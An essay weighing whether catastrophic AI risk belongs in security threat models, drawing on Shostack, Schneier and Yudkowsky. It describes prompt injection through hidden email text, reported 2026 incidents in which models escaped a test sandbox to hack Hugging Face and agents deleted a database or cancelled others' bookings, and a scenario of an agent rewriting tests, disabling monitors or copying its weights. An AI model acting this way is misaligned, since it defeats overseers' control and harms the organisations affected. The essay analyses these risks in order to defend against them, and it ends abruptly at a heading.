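# Catastrophic AI threats: security threat modelling or science fiction?

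## How security practitioners model threats

In September 2026 Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the arguments for an AI doomsday "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said that AI development needed to slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

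Computer security practitioners use threat modelling to decide which dangers deserve their attention. A threat model is a structured account of what a team is protecting, from whom or what, how it could fail, and what the team will do about it. A catastrophic AI threat is a way AI could cause harm on the scale of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars, or worse. Practitioners disagree about whether threats of that size belong in a threat model or in fiction, partly because of how threat modelling works.

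### The vocabulary

Security practitioners mainly use five terms to describe threats. The *asset* is whatever the team wants to protect, such as a hospital's patient records. An *adversary* is a person or group with a reason to steal, alter or destroy the asset. The adversary's *capability* is what they can use in an attack, which might be one stolen password or a government's budget. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that would let the adversary succeed, such as a records server that still accepts its factory password. A *control* is anything that removes the weakness, such as changing the password, or limits the damage, such as keeping a backup in another building.

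The word "threat" is less settled. In technology it usually means an action that can cause harm, but Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that some parts of the security profession also use it for the person who would carry out the action. Definitions of threat modelling also differ in whether they include an attacker. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) says a threat model describes the attackers who might try to subvert a system, along with their capabilities and objective. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of practitioners, defines the activity without mentioning attackers, as analysing representations of a system, such as diagrams, to bring out concerns about security and privacy. This difference hardly matters for the hospital, but it matters for AI because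 one of the main fears is that a system could do harm without anyone attacking it or telling it to.

### Four questions and an email assistant

The most common way of organising threat modelling comes from Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier led the design of a threat modelling tool at Microsoft. Between 2006 and 2014, he arrived at four questions for a team to answer in order. They ask what the team is working on, what can go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it did a good job. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains their wording. The questions aren't specific to computers, and Shostack says they serve equally well for crossing a busy street.

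Suppose a company wants an AI assistant that reads its employees' email and can send replies. Rescorla explains how such an assistant, or *agent*, works. Software called a wrapper sends the AI model the employee's request and a list of available tools, in this case one for reading mail and one for sending it. If the model's output calls for a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, without notifying the employee. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

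*What are we working on?* The team sketches a message's path from a stranger's computer into the company's mailbox, through the wrapper to a model that probably runs on the provider's machines, and back out through the sending tool. The sketch shows two assets, the content of the mailboxes and the company's reputation, which is at risk because anything the assistant sends goes out under an employee's address. If the reading tool has been in service for a year and the sending tool is new, the team concentrates on the sending tool. Packt's *How To Use This Book* gives an earlier version of the question, "What are you building?", which Shostack later dropped. "You" sounded like an outside consultant addressing the people who do the work, and "building" tempted teams to reopen every decision.

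*What can go wrong?* A stranger sends a message containing instructions to collect the mailbox's contents and forward them to an outside address. The instructions might be in white text on a white background so that no human reader notices them. When an employee later asks for a summary of new mail, the wrapper passes the stranger's text to the model, which may call the sending tool because it cannot reliably distinguish text to summarise from commands to follow. Rescorla gives essentially this attack as an example of the technique, which is called *prompt injection*. The adversary only needs to be able to write an email.

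Things can also go wrong with no adversary present. For example, an employee asks the assistant to send the salary table to Alice, and the assistant sends it to the wrong Alice. Ordinary software mostly behaves as programmed, but Rescorla points out that AI models do not behave predictably even for their designers. The same input can produce different outputs on different days, and a model that behaves well in testing may not do so afterwards. By convention, AI safety covers misbehaviour on innocent input and AI security covers misbehaviour on malicious input, though Rescorla concedes that the line blurs. A thorough team would also add the model provider to its list, since the provider handles the company's mail and could misuse it.

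*What are we going to do about it?* Shostack lists the standard responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The company could eliminate the problem by removing the sending tool, but the assistant would lose most of its usefulness. It could transfer some of the loss to an insurer, and it could accept that the assistant will occasionally write a clumsy note to a colleague. For the hostile email it will want mitigation, though nobody yet knows how to secure such systems completely. According to Rescorla, current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to restrict the damage it can do. So the team might require a person to approve every message that leaves the company. That control stops the stranger's theft and gives someone a chance to catch a salary table on its way to an Alice at another firm. It works at the point where damage would occur,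 so the team does not need to know why the model misbehaved.

*Did we do a good job?* Some checks are mechanical, such as whether the team has a diagram and whether it found, recorded and fixed any threats. The team can also attack its own assistant with hostile messages and count how many get through. The Threat Modeling Manifesto softens the question to whether the job was "good enough", which suits beginners. Shostack sees the merit of that but worries that it distracts teams from checking whether penetration tests (attacks they commission on themselves) and incident reports reveal fewer or milder problems over time. All of these checks rely on feedback that arrives within weeks or months, and a team preparing for something that has never happened gets much less of it.

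### Leaving threats out, and ranking the rest

Practitioners deliberately leave some threats out, most obviously because money and engineers' time are limited. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* recommends threat modelling partly because it lets a team focus on the most important systems rather than on whatever problems a test happens to find. Shostack considers a reasoned decision not to do something a proper result of threat modelling. His example is a company that collects pictures of identity documents at signup, never looks at them again, and concludes that securing them is not worth the burden.

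The other reason is responsibility. One team often builds a mobile app while another builds the servers behind it, and Shostack wants each to concentrate on the threats to its own part, since that is the part it can change. He acknowledges the objection that some threats appear only when someone looks at the whole system and its surroundings. Some practitioners, he writes, are haunted by these "compositional threats" and keep widening their analysis to find them. As the analysis widens, the people doing the work have less influence over what it covers, and a smaller share of it leads to anything anyone can act on.

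A catastrophic AI threat is among the most compositional threats. The email team will rightly leave it out of its threat model, because no setting on a mail assistant would affect it. That omission shows only that the threat isn't the team's responsibility. It doesn't show whether the threat is possible, or whether someone else, such as the company that trains the model or a government, should have it in scope. An experienced practitioner may hear a doomsday scenario as a proposal for his own list and reject it for good professional reasons, but neither he nor the person who raised it should treat that rejection as evidence about the scenario.

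For the threats that remain, the usual way to set priorities is to weigh how likely each one is against how much damage it would do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites a definition of risk modelling that lists both likelihood and impact among the factors to assess. In its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication:

expected yearly loss = expected occurrences per year × loss per occurrence

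With figures invented for the purpose, the email team's list might look like this.

| Threat | Occurrences per year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email causes the assistant to leak a mailbox | 0.2 (once in five years) | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| The assistant sends a file to the wrong person | 6 | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| Someone at the model provider misuses the mail | 0.001 (once in a thousand years) | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |

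The third threat has the largest single loss but ranks last. An approval step that costs $30,000 a year and prevents most of the leaks pays for itself on the first row alone. The provider's conduct is probably something to address in the contract. Teams that cannot defend such exact numbers often rate likelihood and impact as high, medium or low, which hides the guesswork a little but follows the same logic.

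Suppose the list also included a catastrophe with a loss of $100 billion. If its chance in a given year is one in a million, the expected loss is $100,000, the same as for the hostile email. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $10 million, and everything else on the list looks trivial. The catastrophe's rank depends entirely on its probability, which nobody knows. The New Indian Express's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* reported in September 2026 that experts had reached no consensus on how likely any of the catastrophic scenarios was. The expected loss also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that counts only damage to itself will enter a small fraction of the $100 billion, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

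### The other meaning of "threat model"

AI safety researchers use "threat model" differently. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of their writing appears, defines it as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The entry credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with a more exact version, in which the ideal threat model has two parts. A *development model* explains how we get artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. A *risk model* explains how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. "Risk story" is a plainer name for the pair and distinguishes it from a security threat model.

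Some people in the field have noticed the conflicting uses of "threat modeling". Chin prefers "risk modeling" because "threat modeling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity and implies a threat actor, while some AI risks have no clear actor behind them. That objection is weaker under the Manifesto's definition, since a team can look for what might go wrong without identifying a threat actor. The larger difference appears when one compares a risk story with Shostack's four questions.

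A risk story answers the second question, what can go wrong, usually at length. It only half answers the first. The development model describes a system, but typically one that does not exist yet, so there is no diagram to draw and often no "we" who are working on it. (The gap is narrower for a company training the next frontier model, because there is such a "we".) The third question goes unanswered, because a story of how AGI leads to catastrophe can be complete in Shah's sense without including any controls or saying who would install them. The fourth also goes unanswered, because without controls there is nothing to check.

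Security engineers and AI safety researchers use "threat model" differently, which explains much of the friction between them. An engineer who is told that there is a "threat model" for human extinction expects a list of assets, weaknesses and controls, but gets a narrative. That narrative may still be true and useful, and AI safety researchers do propose controls, though not as part of what they call the threat model. Chin makes a similar complaint from within AI safety, that writers on extinction mostly describe the risk vaguely and seldom set out concrete steps from present systems to disaster.

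Chin's own method partly fills the blanks. It divides each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then lists measures against each kind of risk, such as identity checks on customers for deliberate misuse and analysis of past failures for accidents. These measures are a partial answer to the third question, although somebody still has to take on the work.

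### Four grades of evidence

Whether a threat merits work depends partly on how good the evidence for it is. Sorting that evidence into four grades is more precise than labelling a threat "speculative".

An *observed* threat has caused harm or a breach outside a test. A *demonstrated* threat has been shown to work in a test or experiment, but nobody has seen it in real use; security researchers call the working demonstration a *proof of concept*. An *argued* threat rests on reasoning about causes, and nobody has demonstrated the whole chain. A *mere possibility* is a threat about which one can say only that it involves no contradiction. People who call a threat speculative may mean that it is argued or that it is merely possible, which are very different objections.

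The grades measure the evidence for a threat, not its likelihood or size. If engineers calculate that a bridge will fail in the next big flood, the collapse is only an argued threat, but they should still close the bridge. Many observed threats are only nuisances. A chain of events is graded as a whole, so if the first step has happened but the last is only inferred, the chain is still argued.

Three examples, some much stranger-sounding than others, show how this sorting works. The first, hidden instructions that hijack an email assistant, is at least a demonstrated threat. Rescorla states flatly that attackers can construct input that makes a model produce results they choose, though he offers the stolen mailbox as an illustration, not a report of an actual crime.

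Until recently, an AI agent leaving its test environment would have counted as an argued threat. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during testing, according to The New Indian Express. Those organisations were not part of the tests, so the breaches count as observed threats. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* attributes the executives' change of heart partly to this shift from hypothetical future systems to the behaviour of existing ones. Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of directing swarms of agents to take control of large parts of the internet. That threat remains argued, since it depends on a longer chain of events.

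The third example is the *paperclip maximiser*, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In it, a machine far more capable than any person has only one goal, which is to make as many paperclips as possible. It does not hate people, but it stops them from switching it off because that would mean fewer paperclips. Their cities and bodies contain matter it can turn into paperclips or paperclip factories, so in time it uses those too, and it continues until it has converted the Earth.

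Bostrom used the paperclip maximiser to illustrate two claims about AI, not to forecast a disaster. The first is that great intelligence does not by itself bring humane aims. The second is that almost any aim, if a capable enough system pursues it without limit, gives that system a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. He picked a silly goal so that nobody could blame the disaster on a wicked one. As a literal prediction, the story is a mere possibility and does not belong in a threat model. The danger the two claims describe is an argued threat, because people can examine and dispute the reasons behind them. Critics and defenders can therefore talk past each other when the critics mean the literal story and the defenders mean the general problem of misdirected goals.

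## The case that AI catastrophe is science fiction

The Associated Press article that quoted Guerrero-Saade's "sci-fi" remark (published in the Los Angeles Times as *How AI could put humanity at risk*) described four ways AI could cause disaster: by setting off a nuclear war, helping someone design a pathogen, pushing people aside because they obstruct its goal, or taking over the internet with a swarm of agents. Guerrero-Saade said such arguments "just don't really hold water". He added that they entice "a certain childish style of thinking" and tempt the frontier laboratories (the companies building the most advanced models) because they help recruit "certain types of folks".

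He is judging the scenarios themselves when he calls the arguments sci-fi and says they don't hold water. His other remarks are about the people who find them attractive and the companies that repeat them. The article doesn't quote his reasons, but other security writers have been giving reasons of this kind for twenty years, mostly about terrorism and hacking.

### Movie-plot threats

In 2005 Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches public policy at Harvard, coined the term *movie-plot threat* for a scenario that causes undue fear "solely because of its specificity". In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (Schneier, 2005), he complained that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials were defending the country against specific scenarios, such as crop dusters spreading anthrax, instead of against terrorism in general.

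Schneier's case begins with the number of possible targets and tactics, which he was estimating by 2009 in blog posts filed under *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"*. The United States had five million commercial buildings alone, and attackers had hundreds of tactics. When someone proposed guarding a university football stadium around the clock, Schneier estimated that some 200,000 stadiums, theatres, churches, schools and similar places had an equal claim to protection. Guarding them all would take a million police officers and cost about $100 billion a year.

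Attackers also adapt. If a government spends billions on protecting subways, terrorists can bomb a bus instead. Schneier gives an example from Thailand in 2007. Militants there had been setting off bombs with mobile phones, so the security forces paid to jam phone signals during their missions. The militants then changed triggers, and police found a modified remote key for a Daihatsu car near the site of an explosion.

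People pay for such defences anyway because a vivid story frightens them more than a statistic does, even though every added detail makes the story less likely to come true as told. Officials go along because visibly defending a particular target protects their careers. If terrorists attack a chemical plant, the public will ask why nobody was guarding chemical plants, and won't be satisfied to hear that officials didn't know the target. Schneier doesn't think more imagination is the solution, and he called it embarrassing when the Department of Homeland Security hired science fiction writers to invent attacks.

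Schneier would rather spend the money on defences that work whatever the plot is. He thinks defences work best well before a terrorist attack, when intelligence and investigation can stop plotters who are still planning, recruiting and raising funds, and after it, when emergency services can limit the damage. British police caught a group that planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives through ordinary detective work, and Schneier believes they would have caught them whatever the target or the explosive. After Hurricane Katrina, he pointed out that emergency response also helps in disasters that involve no attacker.

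Applied to AI, this argument favours spending on detecting intrusions, restoring systems from backups and equipping hospitals, rather than on a separate defence for each doomsday story. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or a runaway program. This is a serious position, and it suits teams with limited budgets.

Calling AI catastrophe a "movie-plot threat" is a weaker criticism than calling it science fiction. Schneier uses the term for threats he thinks planners should not spend money defending against, and he does not mean that they are impossible. He counted the hijackers who flew planes into buildings as a movie-plot threat that had happened, and he reported that Spanish police had foiled a jailbreak by remote-controlled airship. In 2017, when researchers showed that malware on a computer with no network connection could signal to a drone by blinking a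 light, he called that "kind of a movie-plot threat" too.

### Worst-case thinking

Schneier came closer to rejecting doomsday reasoning itself in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010). He recalled a security conference where a moderator asked panelists for their nightmare scenarios, and they described large attacks on the power grid, the financial system and communications. His own answer was "My nightmare scenario is that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios."

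He finds four faults in imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. First, people who reason this way consider only what might go wrong, which is half of any comparison of costs and benefits. Second, they expect anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. Third, the same reasoning can support any policy and its opposite. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without one the lights might go out and society might collapse. Fourth, it rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more room they have to imagine. Debates about AI closely reproduce the third fault, since people can justify a pause by imagining a machine takeover, or a race by imagining that a hostile government builds advanced AI first.

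Schneier calls the habit "possibilistic thinking" and quotes the sociologist Frank Furedi in support. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, Furedi traces the habit to a growing belief that future risks are unknowable as well as unknown, and follows its effects through the response to terrorism and to the millennium bug. The disaster scholar Clarke disagrees. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke treats disasters as a normal part of life, thinks that looking at the worst case can be enlightening as well as frightening, and warns of the dangers of thinking only in probabilities.

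Schneier's complaint is very strong against a threat that is merely possible, but much weaker against one supported by reasons, because examining those reasons is ordinary risk analysis.

Schneier's essay also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change to the status quo. A sceptic can use this rule against anyone who wants to pause or regulate AI development. But a company that proposes to build a system more capable than any before it is also proposing a change, arguably a bigger one. Under Schneier's rule, the company must justify the system to the public, though it need not prove that catastrophe is impossible.

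### Seeing the risks coming

Schneier is less dismissive of AI risk than his vocabulary might suggest. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, which urged the world to treat possible extinction by AI as a priority, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Surprised by the headlines that followed, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He wrote that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements. He also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that more urgent AI harms deserve more weight.

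The writer who gave the sceptics their best-known argument rejects extinction but accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning a million deaths or more, since pandemics and nuclear wars can kill millions of people. His claim differs from Guerrero-Saade's.

The 2023 post also quotes Schneier's book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), where he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" and saw fear of it mostly as a mirror of our own society. Internet-connected cars with drivers, for instance, already had most of the security risks of driverless cars. He repeated the roboticist Rodney Brooks's joke that before any truly dangerous machine there would be somewhat less intelligent and belligerent ones, before those really grumpy ones, and before those merely annoying ones. He concluded, "I think we'll see any new security risks coming long before they get here." He made a partial exception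 for machines that act on the physical world, which he worried were open to *class breaks*, in which one weakness lets an attacker into every system of the same type at once.

His prediction has had one substantial test. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Toner (2026) titled her piece *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) said defenders had feared such an event. But Axios also relayed a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI had failed to notice a hack lasting days, so a kind of accident that people foresee can still go unnoticed when it happens.

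Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who worried about AI doom in 2016 and has since changed his mind, makes a related argument. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate published by the podcaster Liron Shapira, Korman argued that AI can do serious harm without causing extinction, and that people will then have a chance to stop it. He has also written that the focus on extinction "is going to get people killed". Shapira told him to expect sudden changes in kind as AI improves, so that earlier failures might reveal little about later ones. Korman accepted that AI could worsen people's lives, but said nobody had convinced him that they would be unable to reverse it.

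Korman's optimism is justified only if smaller failures come first, someone notices them, people are still able to act afterwards, and they do act. The Hugging Face breach met the first condition and, eventually, the second.

### Cyber-doom

Sceptics can also point to an earlier predicted catastrophe that hasn't happened. American officials and consultants have warned since the 1990s that hackers could bring down the banks, the power grid and the transport system together. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, calls these *cyber-doom* scenarios. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) compared them with the historical record. In an interview with the Technology Liberation Front (2011), Lawson used blackouts, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina to estimate what a disastrous cyberattack might do.

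A later version of *Beyond Cyber-Doom* draws on the history of technology, military history and the sociology of disasters to conclude that the scenarios are unrealistic and belong to a long Western tradition of fearing that technology is out of control. In a complaint similar to Schneier's, Lawson argues that doom stories had pushed the United States towards centralised and militarised measures, including a proposed "kill switch" for the internet, even though research favoured repair, maintenance, modernisation and decentralised systems that people can reorganise for themselves. The publisher's summary of Lawson (2019), *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*, says that after more than two decades of such fears no cyberattack had come close to the predicted effects. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) makes much the same case for Britain, and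 adds that talk of imminent collapse helps Russia to portray the country as weak.

Two decades without a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a cyber catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening each year, which would alarm any government. The chance of getting through twenty years without one would still be:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So a country facing that danger would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing for two decades. Lawson's comparison with real disasters is better evidence, because it concerns how societies cope when their systems do fail. But it is weaker when applied to AI. Unlike a hurricane, a capable AI system that was still pursuing its goal might sabotage the repairs, and so might a determined human attacker. The record of blackouts and storms provides little evidence about either case.

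Overreaction also does harm, so Lawson's critics can't simply answer that it is better to be safe. Dunn Cavelty, in *Cyber-threats*, finds a strong tendency to exaggerate when nobody knows the true level of threat. But she also quotes the security scholar Barry Buzan on the difficulty of setting a threshold for action that is low enough to prepare in time but high enough to avoid paranoia.

### The demand for a proof of concept

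When someone claims that a system is dangerously weak, security researchers customarily ask for a proof of concept. A working exploit settles arguments that could otherwise run for months, and asking for one exposes people who exaggerate. A sceptic who applies this standard to AI will ask anyone predicting human extinction to demonstrate part of how it would happen.

Some people who warn of AI catastrophe have partly conceded the point. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he saw as irresponsible development, wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity, according to the Associated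 Press.

It would be unfair, however, for sceptics to dismiss a detailed account of how everybody dies as a movie plot and also fault Coxon for giving them nothing to check if he declines to provide one. It would be fairer to ask him for the mechanism: what the system would have to be able to do, what would lead it to do it, and why the existing controls would fail. He can explain that without guessing the date or the weapon.

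No one can demonstrate the whole chain, either. No one has produced a nuclear winter, but governments still have good reason to worry about one because scientists can study the smoke, the sunlight and the crops separately. AI researchers can likewise test individual links, such as whether a model can find an unknown software flaw or will work around a restriction. Sceptics can fairly object that the untested links are still arguments. A demonstration also settles less than practitioners sometimes assume. The blinking light and the drone both worked, but Schneier still saw no reason to organise defences around them.

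### What the laboratories gain

Guerrero-Saade's remark about recruitment is one of several arguments from motive. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get extremely rich. Predicting that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is.

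Motive matters when people are asking to be believed on trust. The effect of a warning on a listener's beliefs depends on a ratio:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

If a laboratory would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, because fear helps it hire, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning should change nobody's mind. That is a fair reason to ignore an executive's say-so, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it was before the warning, so it doesn't support the claim that the danger is fictional. It also has no bearing on evidence that others can inspect for themselves.

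Some of the warnings also don't fit a recruiting campaign. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", although a post with more than 125 million views brings other rewards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that same month. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, as Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people* reported. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, thinks that Christiano's board seat undermines his warning, since a person who believed it would be trying to shut OpenAI down. But someone who expects the work to continue without him might sensibly stay to restrain it. Even if Christiano were insincere, that would not change the risk.

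Security companies have commercial interests too. Guerrero-Saade works for SentinelOne, which profits more from customers who worry about future ransomware than from those who worry about extinction, because it has no product to prevent extinction. Two other vendors drew contrasting lessons from the Hugging Face breach. Malwarebytes' *The AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face is a warning* (2026) presented it as a sign of what advanced AI attacks could look like. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, part of a series called "AI Hype vs. Reality", cautioned readers against inflated claims. If vendors with similar commercial interests can send such different messages, knowing those interests doesn't tell a reader which message is right.

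Schneier handles companies' motives better than most writers. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026), he accused OpenAI of turning a major security failure into a PR opportunity and, in the same sentence, called the implications real. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he criticized companies that keep their safety trade-offs secret and ask for trust, and argued that those choices should be made public so that outsiders can check them.

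### Plots and kinds of failure

The movie-plot argument depends on nobody being able to guess the next plot, but people can prepare for a general kind of failure without guessing it. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan describe three events from 2026 that have almost nothing in common as stories. In April, an AI agent hit a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July, models attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to their own test. In August, an agent reportedly booked someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Each system completed its task in a way its controllers did not intend.

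Schneier calls this *genie behaviour*, after the spirits in folk tales who grant wishes exactly as worded. He thinks it will always be possible, because people never spell out everything they mean in an instruction. His examples are King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the paperclip maximiser. Although he has mocked movie-plot threats for two decades, he treats the paperclip maximiser, a famous science-fiction story about AI, as an illustration of a real type of fault.

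His old observation about attackers also applies here. OpenAI could now tell its models that stealing the answers doesn't count, but he expects a clever system to find some other unwelcome route, as the Thai bombers did when the army jammed their phones. That is a reason not to defend against one route at a time, but it is also a reason to worry about any capable system that keeps looking for routes.

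Practitioners can accept all this without believing in doom, or even in "rogue" AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to that word in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She said people were mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy, when the AI had orders to perform the task and the access to do it. Luta Security, a consultancy, likewise says the model did exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated, but still advises every organisation that uses AI to have containment, governance and detection in place. In a keynote at SentinelOne's conference, which the company published as *LABScon26 Replay* (2026), Harvard professor James Mickens argued for hardware that isolates frontier models. These are broad defences, like those Schneier recommended against terrorism, and none of them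 depends on a particular scenario.

Schneier's original argument also has an exception that could matter a good deal for AI. He wrote in 2009 that defending individual targets does make sense if there are only a few, because guarding five targets hinders an attacker who has seven to choose from but not one who has a million. If only a handful of companies can build the most dangerous systems, guarding those companies is a reasonable plan. Schneier doubts that so few can. In his August 2026 essay he argued that smaller, cheaper models with better software around them can match the leading ones, that any American lead is only a few months, and that attempts at control are therefore futile. The more widely the capability has spread, the weaker the case for guarding the laboratories.

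Sceptics can still dispute the scale. A lost database, a break-in at one company and some cancelled gym bookings show that the fault exists in systems people use now. The break-in was serious, but none of these incidents came anywhere near causing a million deaths. To cause a catastrophe, a system would need far more reach, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. Schneier accepts that the fault exists, but in his 2026 essays he and Nathan Sanders call the wealth and power accumulating in AI companies "society's greatest risk".

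## The case that AI catastrophe belongs in a threat model

Security teams routinely defend against attacks that nobody has carried out. A team that discovers an unlocked server locks it, even if it finds no sign of an intruder in the logs. People who want catastrophic AI threats in a threat model argue that defenders should likewise plan for what an adversary could do, and that a capable system pursuing the wrong goal is much like an insider who already has access. They add that defenders shouldn't wait for an incident, because some failures would leave nobody able to try again.

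### Defending against mistaken assumptions

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to fill in with the address the company should send them to. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. The *security mindset* is this habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, instead of whether it normally works.

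*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) extends the idea to advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. It is a dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who can't see why securing software should be harder than getting it to work.

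Coral answers with arithmetic. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is a bad one is then:

10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

At a billion random inputs a second, the first failure would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But an attacker who understands the program might find a bad input within a day. Years of trouble-free use are therefore very weak evidence of what will happen when somebody looks for the flaw.

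Amber concludes that the difficulty lies in having a clever enemy. Coral mostly agrees but says that optimisation matters more. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even without malice. Yudkowsky needs this step to extend the argument from hackers to AI, because an AI that searches hard for ways to reach its goal is such a process.

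He then distinguishes the security mindset from what he calls ordinary paranoia. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the password file, so he encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere. He might even hide seven keys, but a thief who can read the disk can probably read all seven. A better design stores only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can calculate from the password but nobody can feasibly reverse. The designer no longer has to assume that the file will stay secret.

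Yudkowsky wants AI developers to remove assumptions in the same way. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to gain power very fast while running overnight, he replied that the system's safety shouldn't depend on that guess. The developers could have the system measure its own improvement and, if it improves by more than a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the results. He would also have operators approve a new capability before the system uses it, so that nobody has to reach a stop button in time.

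An engineer can use this advice without expecting catastrophe. But it has a large gap, because nobody can yet describe an AI system's goals in a way comparable to cryptographers' quite precise account of what a good hash protects against. Near the end of the dialogue, Yudkowsky drafts the kind of statement he wants, about which networks a training process can and cannot produce, but concedes that it is still too vague.

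### The system as an insider

Security teams plan for insider threats without suspecting any particular employee. An accountant might take a bribe, give in to blackmail or click on a malicious link. Much the same controls apply in each case, so the team can choose them without judging the accountant's character. It limits what the accountant can access, requires a second signature for large payments, and keeps logs that the accountant can't edit.

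The same approach works for an AI agent. A company might have an agent write and run code for its next model. The assets include the training code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the records staff use to check the agent's work. The agent has legitimate credentials for the code and may be able to reach the rest. If its training rewarded it for passing tests, it might rewrite the tests. It might also disable a monitor that keeps interrupting its task, or copy the weights to another machine. The company could keep the records on a system the agent cannot reach, require a person to approve any change to the tests, and issue credentials that expire when each task ends.

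That example answers Shostack's first three questions, and the company can answer the fourth by having its own staff try to defeat the controls. The example turns part of a risk story into an ordinary threat model without settling whether the agent "wants" anything.

An agent is riskier than an accountant in some ways and easier to control in others. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, so a single flaw can appear in all of them at once, as in Schneier's class breaks. The threat of prison also doesn't deter the copies. But the company can read everything the agent wrote, put it in the same situation a hundred times and restore an earlier version, which no employer can do with an accountant.

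How much damage an insider can do depends on access. According to the Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. But they said this could change if governments built AI models into the chain of decisions or if models gained unauthorised access to it. A government considering whether to build them in can use a threat model to assess the risk before it decides.

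### Failures that allow no second attempt

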